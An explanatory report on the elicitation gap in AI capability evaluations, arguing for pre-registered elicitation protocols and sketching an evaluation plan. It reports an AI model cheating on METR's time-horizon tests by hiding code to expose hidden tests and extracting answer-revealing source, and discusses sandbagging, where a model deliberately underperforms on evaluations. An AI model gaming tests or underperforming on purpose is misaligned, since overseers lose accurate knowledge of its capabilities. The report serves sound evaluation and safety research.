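# Pre-registering elicitation protocols for AI capability evaluations and bounding the elicitation gap

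## What the elicitation gap is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do on a set of tasks. This report covers tasks that bear on serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Elicitation means drawing out a trained model's abilities through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The same model's score can vary greatly depending on how well evaluators do this, so a result always describes a model together with a method. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the best score that a stated set of actors could reach by a stated date, using stated methods and budgets. The gap matters because people who want to misuse a model will not limit themselves to the evaluators' method.

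### The same model under two scaffolds

A harmless example shows how large the gap can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. Scores compare the number of actions used with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results on the same set of games under two harnesses. A harness, or scaffold, is the program around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Astra's best score was 62.7% under the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. Its best score was 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

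ARC Prize publishes both because it uses them for different purposes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so the models can be compared fairly. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. Anyone assessing how dangerous a model could be in other people's hands needs the second kind of figure, because those people will turn the memory features on.

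OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness had lowered the score by discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn, and by dropping the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but the later Astra figures come from the benchmark's maintainer and support the same conclusion.

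### Where elicitation enters an evaluation

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer's essay for the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. First, the developer specifies a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code per month. Second, it constructs a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. Third, it elicits the model's best performance on that proxy, which is the step where the elicitation gap arises. Fourth, it extrapolates from the result to the risk metric.

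A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, so a developer may release a model that scores below it with lighter safeguards. The score may also serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that safety cases often rest on the premise that a model which does not demonstrate a capability under evaluation probably cannot cause harm with it. The part of a safety case that relies on this premise is called the inability argument. A large enough elicitation gap defeats this argument, because the model then scores below the threshold with the evaluators' method and above it with someone else's.

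METR (2024), a research organisation that tests the autonomous abilities of AI models, therefore advises evaluators to measure the capabilities a model could reach with plausible improvement after training, rather than test the model exactly as it comes. Thieves, laboratory employees or the users of a published model might modify it. Even where nobody can do that, the users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools. METR adds that outside evaluators may suspect a developer of adjusting a model to fail the particular tasks in the test, and that active elicitation makes that deception harder.

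### The techniques

Prompting is the technique that takes the least effort. The evaluator writes instructions that lead the model to reason in steps or split a task into parts. The evaluator can also give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. A scaffold organises the work over many steps, feeds results back to the model, manages its limited memory, and sometimes runs several copies of the model that plan, act and criticise one another. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists these techniques and cites research estimating that their effect is comparable to that of five to twenty times more training compute.

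*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five current models on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. For one model, Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points on the harder questions. This figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the other two, so the difference may not be due entirely to how the scaffolds organise the work.

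Evaluators using repeated attempts count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This suits dangers where an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked, as with many software exploits. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models resubmit answers within a run. Scores rose on all five benchmarks where they tested this, with gains ranging from 6.4 points on a set of research-level mathematics problems to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

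Selection among answers is used when nothing shows which attempt was right. The evaluator generates several candidates and uses a vote, a rule or a second model to choose one. The two techniques can give different results. When McFadyen and colleagues gave their models no feedback and credited only the first or last submission instead of the best, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, though a small pilot suggested that using a model to select the answer could recover much of the loss on some of them.

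Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a modest number of further examples. Evaluators can use it to teach the model the dangerous task directly, or to produce a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. Improvements made after a model's initial training, whether through better scaffolds or fine-tuning, are usually called post-training enhancements.

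### A formal definition

Let S(m, e, T) be the expected score of model m on task set T under elicitation method e. A method here means the whole recipe: the prompt, tools and scaffold, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them, any fine-tuning, and the computing budget. Let E be a set of methods. The elicitation gap is then

G(m, e, T; E) = max over e′ in E of S(m, e′, T) − S(m, e, T)

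In the Astra example, if E contains the two harnesses at each of the six reasoning settings that ARC Prize tested, and the published scores are treated as exact, the maximum score is 99.9%. The gap would be 37.2 points for an evaluator who had run only the Standard harness at its best setting, and 82.4 points for one who had run it only at low effort. It would be zero for an evaluator who had used the Provider Adapter harness at high effort, but only relative to those twelve methods. The gap is negative if the evaluators' method lies outside E and beats everything in it, which can happen when they use a helpful-only model that outsiders cannot obtain. A negative gap makes an inability argument safer.

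The elicitation gap depends on which methods E contains. If E contains every method anyone might ever devise, no finite test can bound the gap, because testing some methods doesn't limit how high the others could score. The only limit on those scores is the top of the scoring scale. A usable definition therefore has to index E by actor, budget, access and date.

AISI notes that actors differ in their technical skill at elicitation, the subject expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the output, and the computing power they can pay for. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can likely outperform amateurs but might not match a nation state, whose abilities are hard to estimate because the relevant information is secret.

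How much a larger budget raises scores depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues plotted scores against the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in each run. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. On a software engineering benchmark, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so a failure there may mean only that the budget ran out. The researchers deliberately kept their techniques simple and present the results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. The budget should also include the money and labour spent building the method before any run begins.

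An actor's access to a model determines which elicitation techniques they can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access, from models that outsiders cannot use, to models available only through an application or API, to models that users can fine-tune on the developer's servers, to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. People who have the weights can remove safeguards and retrain the model as they like. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do much the same.

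The date is needed because methods keep improving while the model stays fixed. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones, and the best scaffold raised a weaker model's score on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs by 0.423, to 0.912 out of 1. Evaluators who tested the weaker model before such strong models existed could not have included those scaffolds. Redwood Research concedes in its essay that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", and recommends forecasting improvements and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. Repeating the evaluation works only while the developer controls the model and can respond to a bad result. Nobody can recall published weights, so an open-weight model has no natural cutoff date.

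Even with all four fixed, E contains more methods than anyone will try. Bounding the gap therefore also requires an argument that the untried methods would do little better than the tried ones, and such an argument is unlikely to succeed unless E is limited.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model completes a task under some method, it can do the task. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on the maximum score over any set of elicitation methods that includes the one used. A failure gives no matching upper bound, because another method might succeed. Barnett and Thiergart illustrate this with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, it first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common class of memory error. With the Naptime scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. A safety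 case that treated 5% as the model's limit would have been wrong by 95 percentage points.

Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have reached the best possible elicitation, or to quantify how hard they tried. They can report inputs such as engineering time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI agents can complete, and put less effort into the rest. But nobody knows how to use that time to estimate how far a result is from the maximum, and METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

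Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability within the current paradigm. They are right if E is unrestricted. But they accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse risk if those evaluators were better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, which amounts to a bound over a limited E. If skilled and varied effort fails to elicit an ability, that is also some evidence that the model lacks it. Such evidence can support an estimate of how likely a given actor is to succeed, even where it cannot support a guarantee.

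### Standing in for a person, standing in for the model

Clymer's essay separates two purposes of elicitation, and the same techniques may be good enough for one and useless for the other. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. A red team plays the part of the adversary. As long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed, evaluators can judge how well the red team does this mostly by comparing its labour and skill with the adversary's. Clymer's example is a red team of a hundred full-time contractors, which is larger than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and whose members are probably more skilled. Both the red team and the adversaries can read about better methods when researchers publish them.

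"Generalization-bounding" elicitation deals with the possibility that the model itself performs differently in deployment because some input there unlocks dangerous behaviour that the test inputs did not. The worrying case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. Here evaluators substitute a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might, and the number of evaluators is little indication of whether they have found such a version. Fine-tuning is one way to produce it, under conditions that Clymer sets out. Barnett and Thiergart similarly distinguish misuse, where only the abilities that humans can elicit matter, from a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities that its evaluators never found.

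In the formal definition, E for human-bounding elicitation consists of the things people would do to the model. For generalization-bounding elicitation, E must also include the conditions of deployment, whether or not anyone is trying to elicit anything.

### Errors that are not the elicitation gap

A measured score can also mislead because of sampling error, which comes from using a limited number of runs and questions. More runs and questions reduce this error but don't fix a poor elicitation method. The two problems are easy to confuse when the gap is small. Starace reports the best scaffold's score minus the worst's, which cannot be negative, so three equally good scaffolds would usually show some difference by chance. He resampled the questions 5,000 times to put an interval around each difference. Without an interval, GPT-5.5's 4-point difference on the 53 easier questions would be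 weak evidence that the scaffolds differ.

The elicitation gap is defined for a task set T, so it does not measure how well T represents the real danger. Even with perfect elicitation on T, the tasks may be too narrow a proxy, or the test environment may block routes to harm that exist in the real world. Weak elicitation is only one part of the "evals gap", the broader shortage of evaluations that are good and numerous enough for the decisions that depend on them.

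Other errors push the score up. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, and METR recommends collecting specific evidence of this, such as long verbatim quotation of an existing solution, before excluding a task with a high score. Evaluators may also overfit their method to the tuning set, the tasks they can use to improve it, so that the gains do not carry over to the evaluation set, the separate tasks kept for the final score. A much higher score on the tuning set than on the evaluation set is a warning sign. METR's guide to autonomy evaluations also cautions that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious ones, meaning failures with an easily fixed cause such as a bug or a refusal. Such inflation can hide an elicitation gap, since a badly elicited model that has memorised some of the answers may still get a plausible score.

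## Why the elicitation method should be fixed before the test

Evaluators choose the prompts, tools, budgets, stopping points and scoring rules used to test a model. If they make these choices after seeing results, they can raise or lower the score without learning anything about the model, and readers cannot tell. Other sciences deal with this problem through pre-registration, in which researchers record a timestamped plan before they see any results and later report every departure from it.

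### Pre-registration in medicine and psychology

Trials that favour a drug are more likely to be published, so drugs look better than they are to a doctor who reads only the journals. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that journals published 98% of positive antidepressant trials and 48% of negative ones. An editorial in *Neurobiology of Language* recounts that the US government came to require the registration of all large clinical trials. Most jurisdictions now require regulators to approve a trial's methods and analysis plan in advance, according to *PREP-Eval*, a 2026 manuscript by Carro, Burnell and colleagues that proposes a similar system for AI evaluations.

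Psychologists upload their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis to a public repository, such as the Open Science Framework, before they collect data. Since 2013 some journals have also offered Registered Reports. The journal reviews the introduction and methods before the study begins, and can agree at that point to publish it whatever the outcome. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* describes the history of this format.

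Registration is meant to prevent three practices. The first is selective reporting, in which researchers run several studies or measure several outcomes and publish only the ones that worked. The second is watching the data come in and stopping when the result suits them, which turns a passing fluctuation into a finding. The third is p-hacking, in which they try different exclusions and tests after seeing the data until one gives the answer they want. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, describe the case of Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, which became famous for findings such as larger plates making people overeat. Investigators found that the lab had often sliced, reanalysed and selectively reported its data, and journals retracted eighteen of its papers.

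Researchers can do all this without meaning to deceive anyone. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* points out that there are many legitimate ways to analyse the same data, so researchers can convince themselves that the favourable ones are right.

### How well it works

Registered studies report fewer successes than others, as we would expect if registration curbs these practices. *Preregistration in practice* summarises three comparisons from psychology. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of pre-registered publications and 79% of others, with median effect sizes of 0.16 and 0.36 respectively. Toth and colleagues found positive results in 48% of pre-registered studies and 66% of others. Scheel and colleagues found the widest difference, with positive results in 44% of Registered Reports and 96% of ordinary articles. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical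 cancer biology* reports that this last comparison covered 71 Registered Reports and 152 articles from the same outlets and period.

A 96% success rate among psychology studies is too high to come from honest reporting. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* puts the average power of these studies, their chance of detecting an effect that exists, at 78% for large effects and 23% for small ones. Even if every hypothesis were true and every effect large, about a fifth of the studies should have failed to detect an effect.

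The comparisons are weaker evidence about what registration causes, because researchers chose whether to register, and those who did may have been more careful or tested less likely hypotheses. Registration doesn't seem to lower the quality of the work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers judged Registered Reports against ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and no lower on any of 19 criteria, though the study covered only 29 Registered Reports.

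Registration has known weaknesses too. Many plans are too vague to rule anything out, and readers have to check for themselves whether the researchers followed them. Toth and colleagues also found that pre-registered studies gave a reason for their sample size far more often than other studies (72% against 29%), but studies that gave a reason did not tend to have larger samples. This matters for elicitation because registration may likewise lead researchers to document their effort better without increasing it.

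### When a low score is the convenient one

A developer advertising a model wants a high score, just as a drug company wants its trial to show an effect. But near a capability threshold, the developer has an incentive to get a low score, which can let it avoid extra safeguards or a delayed release.

A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything. It can give the model a small token budget, reuse a scaffold built for an older model, spend two days on prompts when two weeks would have helped, or count refusals as inability. If it has several runs, it can report a low one and call the others preliminary.

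A drug trial's sponsor usually wants to find an effect, so a trial too small to detect one works against its interests. A developer whose model is near a capability threshold wants the evaluation to find that the model lacks the ability in question, and too little elicitation effort will produce that result even if the model has it. The registered plan therefore has to commit evaluators to a minimum elicitation effort as well as to an analysis.

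### Ten configurations with the same ability

Suppose evaluators try ten configurations of prompt and scaffold. Each has a true success rate of 30%, so none is better than any other, and each runs on 50 fresh tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

Among ten independent scores that vary in this way, the highest is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, and the lowest is about as far below it. The evaluators should therefore expect a best score near 40% and a worst near 20%, even if there is no difference in ability.

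If the capability threshold is 25%, a developer that names one configuration in advance has a 22% chance of scoring below it by luck, while one that runs all ten configurations and reports the lowest score has a 92% chance. A developer can also get a score below the threshold by checking the running score after the first ten tasks and ending the test if it is below 25%, which happens about 38% of the time.

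Reporting the highest score misleads in the other direction, because the top configuration's extra ten points come from luck and it would average 30% on new tasks. Larger runs reduce the problem, but even with 500 tasks per configuration, the expected highest and lowest scores are about 33% and 27%. The example also assumes that each configuration gets different tasks. If all ten share the same tasks, the spread is usually narrower, because an easy or hard set raises or lowers all their scores together.

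Real configurations can produce very different scores, as the two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra did, so evaluators cannot dismiss a spread in scores as noise. They need fresh data to find out how much of the spread is noise.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah found a similar spread in real models. They ran 20 models in 11 configurations, which varied the wording, the examples, the sampling settings and whether items came singly or in batches. In one task, the model read two days of a person's food diary and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a study reporting much more than 50% would have found an effect that didn't exist. Grok 4.20's estimate of how often the second day was lower ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on the configuration.

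Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as successfully p-hacked if it reached 53%. In 32 of 44 such cases (73%), the same configuration fell short of 53% on the next model released. They present this as evidence that p-hacks seldom transfer between models, but luck alone would produce a similar failure rate. If every answer were a coin toss, a configuration tested on 100 diary pairs would fall short of 53% about 69% of the time. Most of what a p-hacker would have gained in this task may therefore have been luck, as in the ten-configuration example.

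### One set of runs, three results

The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of run. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

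| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Sol's behaviour is the same in every row. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that whether Sol ranks below that model or far above it depends on the rule. The larger figures are also unreliable because only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more.

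Each rule has a fault. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success treats exploiting a flaw in the test as an ability to do the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

Because METR already had a standard rule, readers can see that it didn't invent one to suit Sol, and they can see from the two alternatives how much the result depends on that choice. The 11.3-hour figure could still be wrong, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but a registered plan could also have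 stated in advance what evidence METR would use if the main measurement failed. This matters somewhat here because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, although METR reports that their review didn't change its conclusions.

### Elicitation is a search

Pre-registering an elicitation method can look like a mistake because evaluators improve the method as they test. They read transcripts, notice the model failing for a trivial reason, fix the cause and try again. They cannot list the fixes beforehand because they find them by working with the model. A plan that froze the prompt and scaffold would prevent these fixes, which would lower the score and widen the elicitation gap. It would also give a developer that wanted a low score a respectable excuse for getting one.

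This objection is right about any plan that fixes the winning prompt. A plan can instead fix the search: the kinds of technique evaluators will try, how much labour and computing they will use, when they will stop, and how they will pick and score the winner. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes this kind of plan. The institute registers its protocols or guidelines for tuning prompts, tools and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). It does not register the final prompts, set-up and hyperparameters (settings such as the randomness of the output), because its staff work those out once they have the model.

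A free search biases the score only if evaluators search and score on the same tasks. In the ten-configuration example, evaluators who pick the configuration that scored 40% on a tuning set should expect it to score 30% on a separate evaluation set, which is correct. They can look at the tuning results as often as they like, but they need to commit to running the configuration that did best in tuning, because otherwise they could choose a weak one.

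The stopping rule is easier to get wrong. If evaluators stop when the score looks comfortably low, they again let the result determine how much elicitation they do. The rule should depend on how much they have spent, or on whether recent work is still producing gains, not on which side of the threshold the score falls. Stopping early is safe if the model has already shown the dangerous ability beyond reasonable doubt, since more elicitation would only confirm it.

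If someone publishes a better technique during the test, such as a new scaffold, evaluators should use it, and the registration should allow this. Extra effort cannot make a model look less capable than it is, so the registered budget should be a minimum. Evaluators may exceed it if they report the extra work and confirm any gain on fresh tasks, but they need a strong justification for cutting effort.

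A registered plan can still change a lot. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit in the neighbouring field of neural prediction systems, logged 147 amendments with a verification record for each, and kept every negative result. But a reader has to work through that many amendments to judge whether the original plan constrained anything.

Fixing the elicitation method in advance doesn't help if the plan is vague. "We will iterate on prompts until performance stops improving" commits evaluators to almost nothing unless the plan also specifies the hours, the techniques and a test for improvement. Even a precise plan fixes only the quantity of work. Someone who has built scaffolds for years may achieve more in forty hours than someone without that experience would in four hundred, and evaluators can't register ideas they haven't had yet.

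### Looking before registering

Pre-registration protects a study only if the researchers have not already seen the results. Medical trials meet this condition because the patients have yet to take the drug. Thomas and colleagues point out that the condition fails for language models, because anyone can run a released model, adjust the configuration and then register the version that worked. A developer can do this even more easily, since it has its own model throughout training. The timestamp on a plan therefore doesn't prove that nobody tested the model before filing it.

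Their remedy is to register the experiment and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and Grok 4.20 was released six days later. Seven configurations had given a false result on the model released just before registration, but six of them did not give one on Grok 4.20.

Safety evaluators cannot swap models like this, because they are asking about one particular model. They can still follow the same order of events by developing their search procedure on existing models and registering it before the new one finishes training, or at least before they get access to it. The AI Security Institute writes, reviews and approves its experiments, along with a draft report of results, before it begins setting up the model for testing. An outside evaluator can document the date on which it received access. A developer testing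 its own model has no such date, so it would have to let somebody inspect its records of earlier runs.

Carro and colleagues suggest another deterrent, which is to let reviewers demand changes to a plan before approving it. If they do, a team that has secretly finished its study will have results from the wrong design. This probably works less well for AI than for medicine, because a developer can often rerun an evaluation in days, while repeating a clinical trial can take years.

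### Weak plans, faithfully followed

Registration helps readers see whether evaluators followed their plan, but not whether the plan was good. An evaluator who had registered only the Standard harness for GPT-6 Astra, followed the plan exactly and reported every run would have published an honest, reproducible score that was 37 points too low. Readers could not have detected the shortfall from the deviation log.

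Registration also does not address sandbagging, since a model can underperform on purpose as easily under a registered procedure as under an improvised one.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) treats adequate elicitation as an assumption that evaluators should state openly and defend. They can state it by registering a plan, but they need other evidence to defend it, such as comparisons with different methods. In 2024, the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit the most that a well-motivated actor could.

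Reviewing the plan before the test is the most promising way to catch a weak plan, and Registered Reports already include this step. A critic who sees a plan with no fine-tuning and a budget of two days can object while there is still time to change it. Plans for testing dangerous capabilities may contain sensitive details, so the reviewer might have to be a regulator or a trusted third party. For such cases, Carro and colleagues let teams register privately and share the plan with secure reviewers.

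### Who recommends it and who uses it

PREP-Eval is the most detailed proposal. It divides an evaluation into six phases:

1. Set the goals and objectives.
2. Design the evaluation, including the analysis.
3. Write the project plan, and pre-register it.
4. Collect the data, starting with pilots.
5. Analyse the data.
6. Draw conclusions, review the process, and file a final report that explains every deviation.

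Pilots come after registration, so the team expects to adjust its set-up once it has run the system, and it documents each change. Elicitation fits into the same stage. Carro and colleagues respond to two common complaints about pre-registration, that it demands too much work at the start and that it prevents exploration. They argue that the early work prevents expensive surprises later, and that teams may explore freely if they make clear which decisions came after registration.

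They also concede that the protocol can be counterproductive for purely exploratory work, well-understood routine tests and evaluations on very short timelines. The last exception is awkward because tests before a model's release often have to finish within weeks. The AI Security Institute instead responds to this time pressure by preparing everything in advance, so that it can start as soon as the model arrives. The two positions are compatible if evaluators write the plan before they receive the model, since waiting until then leaves too little time.

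There is little evidence so far that PREP-Eval works. The manuscript demonstrates the protocol on five studies that other researchers had already published and one hypothetical case. None of the six tests whether registering first would have changed a result. The institute's account is more useful as evidence of practice. However, the institute says it pre-registers for clarity about the report, less work during testing and time for quality checks, and does not list preventing evaluators from choosing a convenient result as an aim. Its list of what it registers also includes no budget or stopping rule.

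Other publications also recommend pre-registration, but in less detail. According to Carro and colleagues, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), on general-purpose AI, calls pre-registration a gold standard at the design stage. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, asks whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before the developers built the evaluation. These endorsements are not all independent. Patricia Paskov, for example, co-wrote both the RAND document and PREP-Eval.

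*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, carries more official weight. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document describes pre-registration as "considered best practice" for AI evaluations, but only in the list of terms at the back, in wording close to the UK institute's. Its steps for evaluators do not include pre-registration. They call for documenting each change made during elicitation, with its reason and its effect on the results, and for tuning on data that is not used for the final score. An evaluator could follow all of these steps and still wait to see the scores before deciding how long to keep searching. The document also largely leaves agentic evaluations, in which models use tools over many steps, to other guidance, although the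 choice of scaffold matters most in those tests.

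## Writing the elicitation protocol

Evaluators writing an elicitation plan can start from two official guides. UK AISI summarised its staff checklist in its *Science of Evaluations* series in July 2025, and the international network published its *Best Practice* document a year later.

The two differ mainly in emphasis. AISI treats elicitation as both an experiment and a craft. For the experiment, its researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and check that the tuning tasks resemble the evaluation tasks and that no answers leak from one set to the other. For the craft, they fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report negative results so that colleagues do not repeat the same work. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that are still developing.

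The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more detail than AISI's summary on settings and records, and less on building scaffolds. It also gives percentages for dividing up the tasks, which the summary does not. But it refers readers to the UK protocol for more on that division, so the two guides aren't independent. Neither the summary nor the network's document gives a minimum budget or a stopping rule, so evaluators have to write these themselves.

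A harmless example shows what each part of a plan has to contain. A university lets students use laptops without internet access in its advanced programming exam. A developer is about to publish a small model that runs on a laptop, and the university wants to know whether students could use it to pass. The university has 120 unpublished exam problems and hires evaluators to test the model on them.

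### The decision and the threshold

The plan should begin with the decision that the result will inform. INESIA, the French government's institute for AI evaluation, makes this the first step for evaluators with limited resources. According to AISI's summary of INESIA's advice, evaluators should establish who will use the work and which results would change what happens next.

Here the university will ban laptops if a student could get the model to solve 40% of the problems. It chose 40% because that is the pass mark. A threshold tied to a real consequence is easier to defend than one chosen because it is a round number, and it is harder to change later.

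The evaluators also register a rule for turning a score into a decision. Under this rule, the laptops stay if the upper 95% confidence limit on the model's success rate, plus an elicitation margin of five percentage points, is below 40%. The margin allows for the higher success rate that better elicitation might produce. Five points is a placeholder, and a real plan would have to give evidence for the figure.

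*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the decision criteria, harm categories, sampling strategy and "target detectable rates". A detectable rate is the lowest success rate that a test is large enough to catch. If a model failed all 28 problems in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 10%. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many times, so evaluators of a dangerous capability would need a much larger test.

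### Whom the evaluators stand in for

The evaluators could stand in for a typical student or for the most capable one. The typical student better represents the class, but one capable student can share a method with everyone else. The plan therefore describes a good programmer with 100 hours to prepare over the term, £300 for rented computing and a free copy of the model. This student can also use anything that classmates or strangers publish before the exam in May. The entry specifies the actor's skill, time, money, access and cutoff date.

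Evaluators of a dangerous capability often consider several actors, such as a lone amateur and a criminal group. They can test with the strongest actor's budget and work out the results for some smaller budgets from the same logs, for instance by ignoring everything after a certain number of tokens. They cannot do this for skill, because an expert's scaffold is little evidence of what an amateur would have built.

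### Model versions and access

Testing the public release version shows how the product will behave at launch, but it doesn't distinguish refusals from inability. A helpful-only version removes most of the refusals, but its different training may also have changed its abilities, so evaluators should try both versions on the tuning set and continue with the stronger one. The exam model sometimes refuses a problem that it recognises as an exam question. A student could train the model to stop refusing these problems, so the evaluators plan to do the same.

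The evaluators must also choose which copy of the model to run. Models on laptops usually have rounded parameters to save memory, which can make them less capable. The evaluators should use the best copy that fits on a student's laptop, because a stronger one would overstate what students can do in the exam. Rounding can also lower a score by accident, when a company hosting the model for the evaluators serves a cheaper, rounded copy. The network therefore advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

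Evaluators can download an open-weight model's weights like anyone else, but with a closed model they can do only what the developer allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort that access by depth in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Access | What evaluators can do | What this means for elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product | Safeguards and rate limits can hide what the model can do |
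| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, in some cases with a helpful-only version, visible reasoning or safety filters switched off | Prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts are possible, and refusals are easier to tell from inability |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on their own data, change how the model picks its words, and see some internal values | Evaluators can teach the model the task and estimate success rates more precisely |
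| White-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings, and design their own training objective | Evaluators can look for abilities that no prompt has brought out |

Developers often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access may be suitable when a decision to deploy depends on the result, as it does in almost any test against a capability threshold. They acknowledge that evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets or work out parts of the model's design, but they think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

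Evaluators also need enough time with the model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests. But longer access gives the developer more time to change the model before release, so the plan should name the exact version under test and commit the evaluators to repeating the final run if a different one ships.

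Evaluators should get the developer's offer of access in writing before they register their plan. If the actor they stand in for can fine-tune the model and they cannot, their result is not an upper bound on what that actor could do, and they should say so in the plan.

### Techniques and budgets

The exam plan sets a minimum of 120 staff hours:

- 15 hours on prompts
- 35 hours on a scaffold that lets the model run its code against the sample tests printed in each question
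- 10 hours on repeated attempts and ways of choosing among them
- 40 hours on fine-tuning with past papers
- 20 hours for ideas that come up along the way

Without this division, the evaluators could spend all 120 hours on prompts, which are easy and pleasant to work on, and never reach fine-tuning. The total is larger than the student's 100 hours. The plan also records who will do the work and which scaffolds they have built before.

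The network says evaluators can improve prompts by hand or have a language model do it. Someone working by hand reads the transcripts and may notice that the model misunderstood the instructions. An automated search tries far more wordings, but with so many attempts, one may suit the tuning problems by luck. The exam evaluators start by hand and automate later.

The university isn't comparing models, so the evaluators should use whatever prompt works best with this one. When a test compares several models, the network recommends scoring them all the same way and standardising the rest of the protocol only as strictly as the test's purpose requires.

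Students have half an hour per exam problem, and their laptops produce about 20 tokens a second, so the token budget is 36,000 tokens per problem, shared across all attempts. An attacker with rented servers has no such physical limit, so evaluators would have to base the budget on the most that the attacker could plausibly spend. If scores are still rising at that budget, evaluators should report this.

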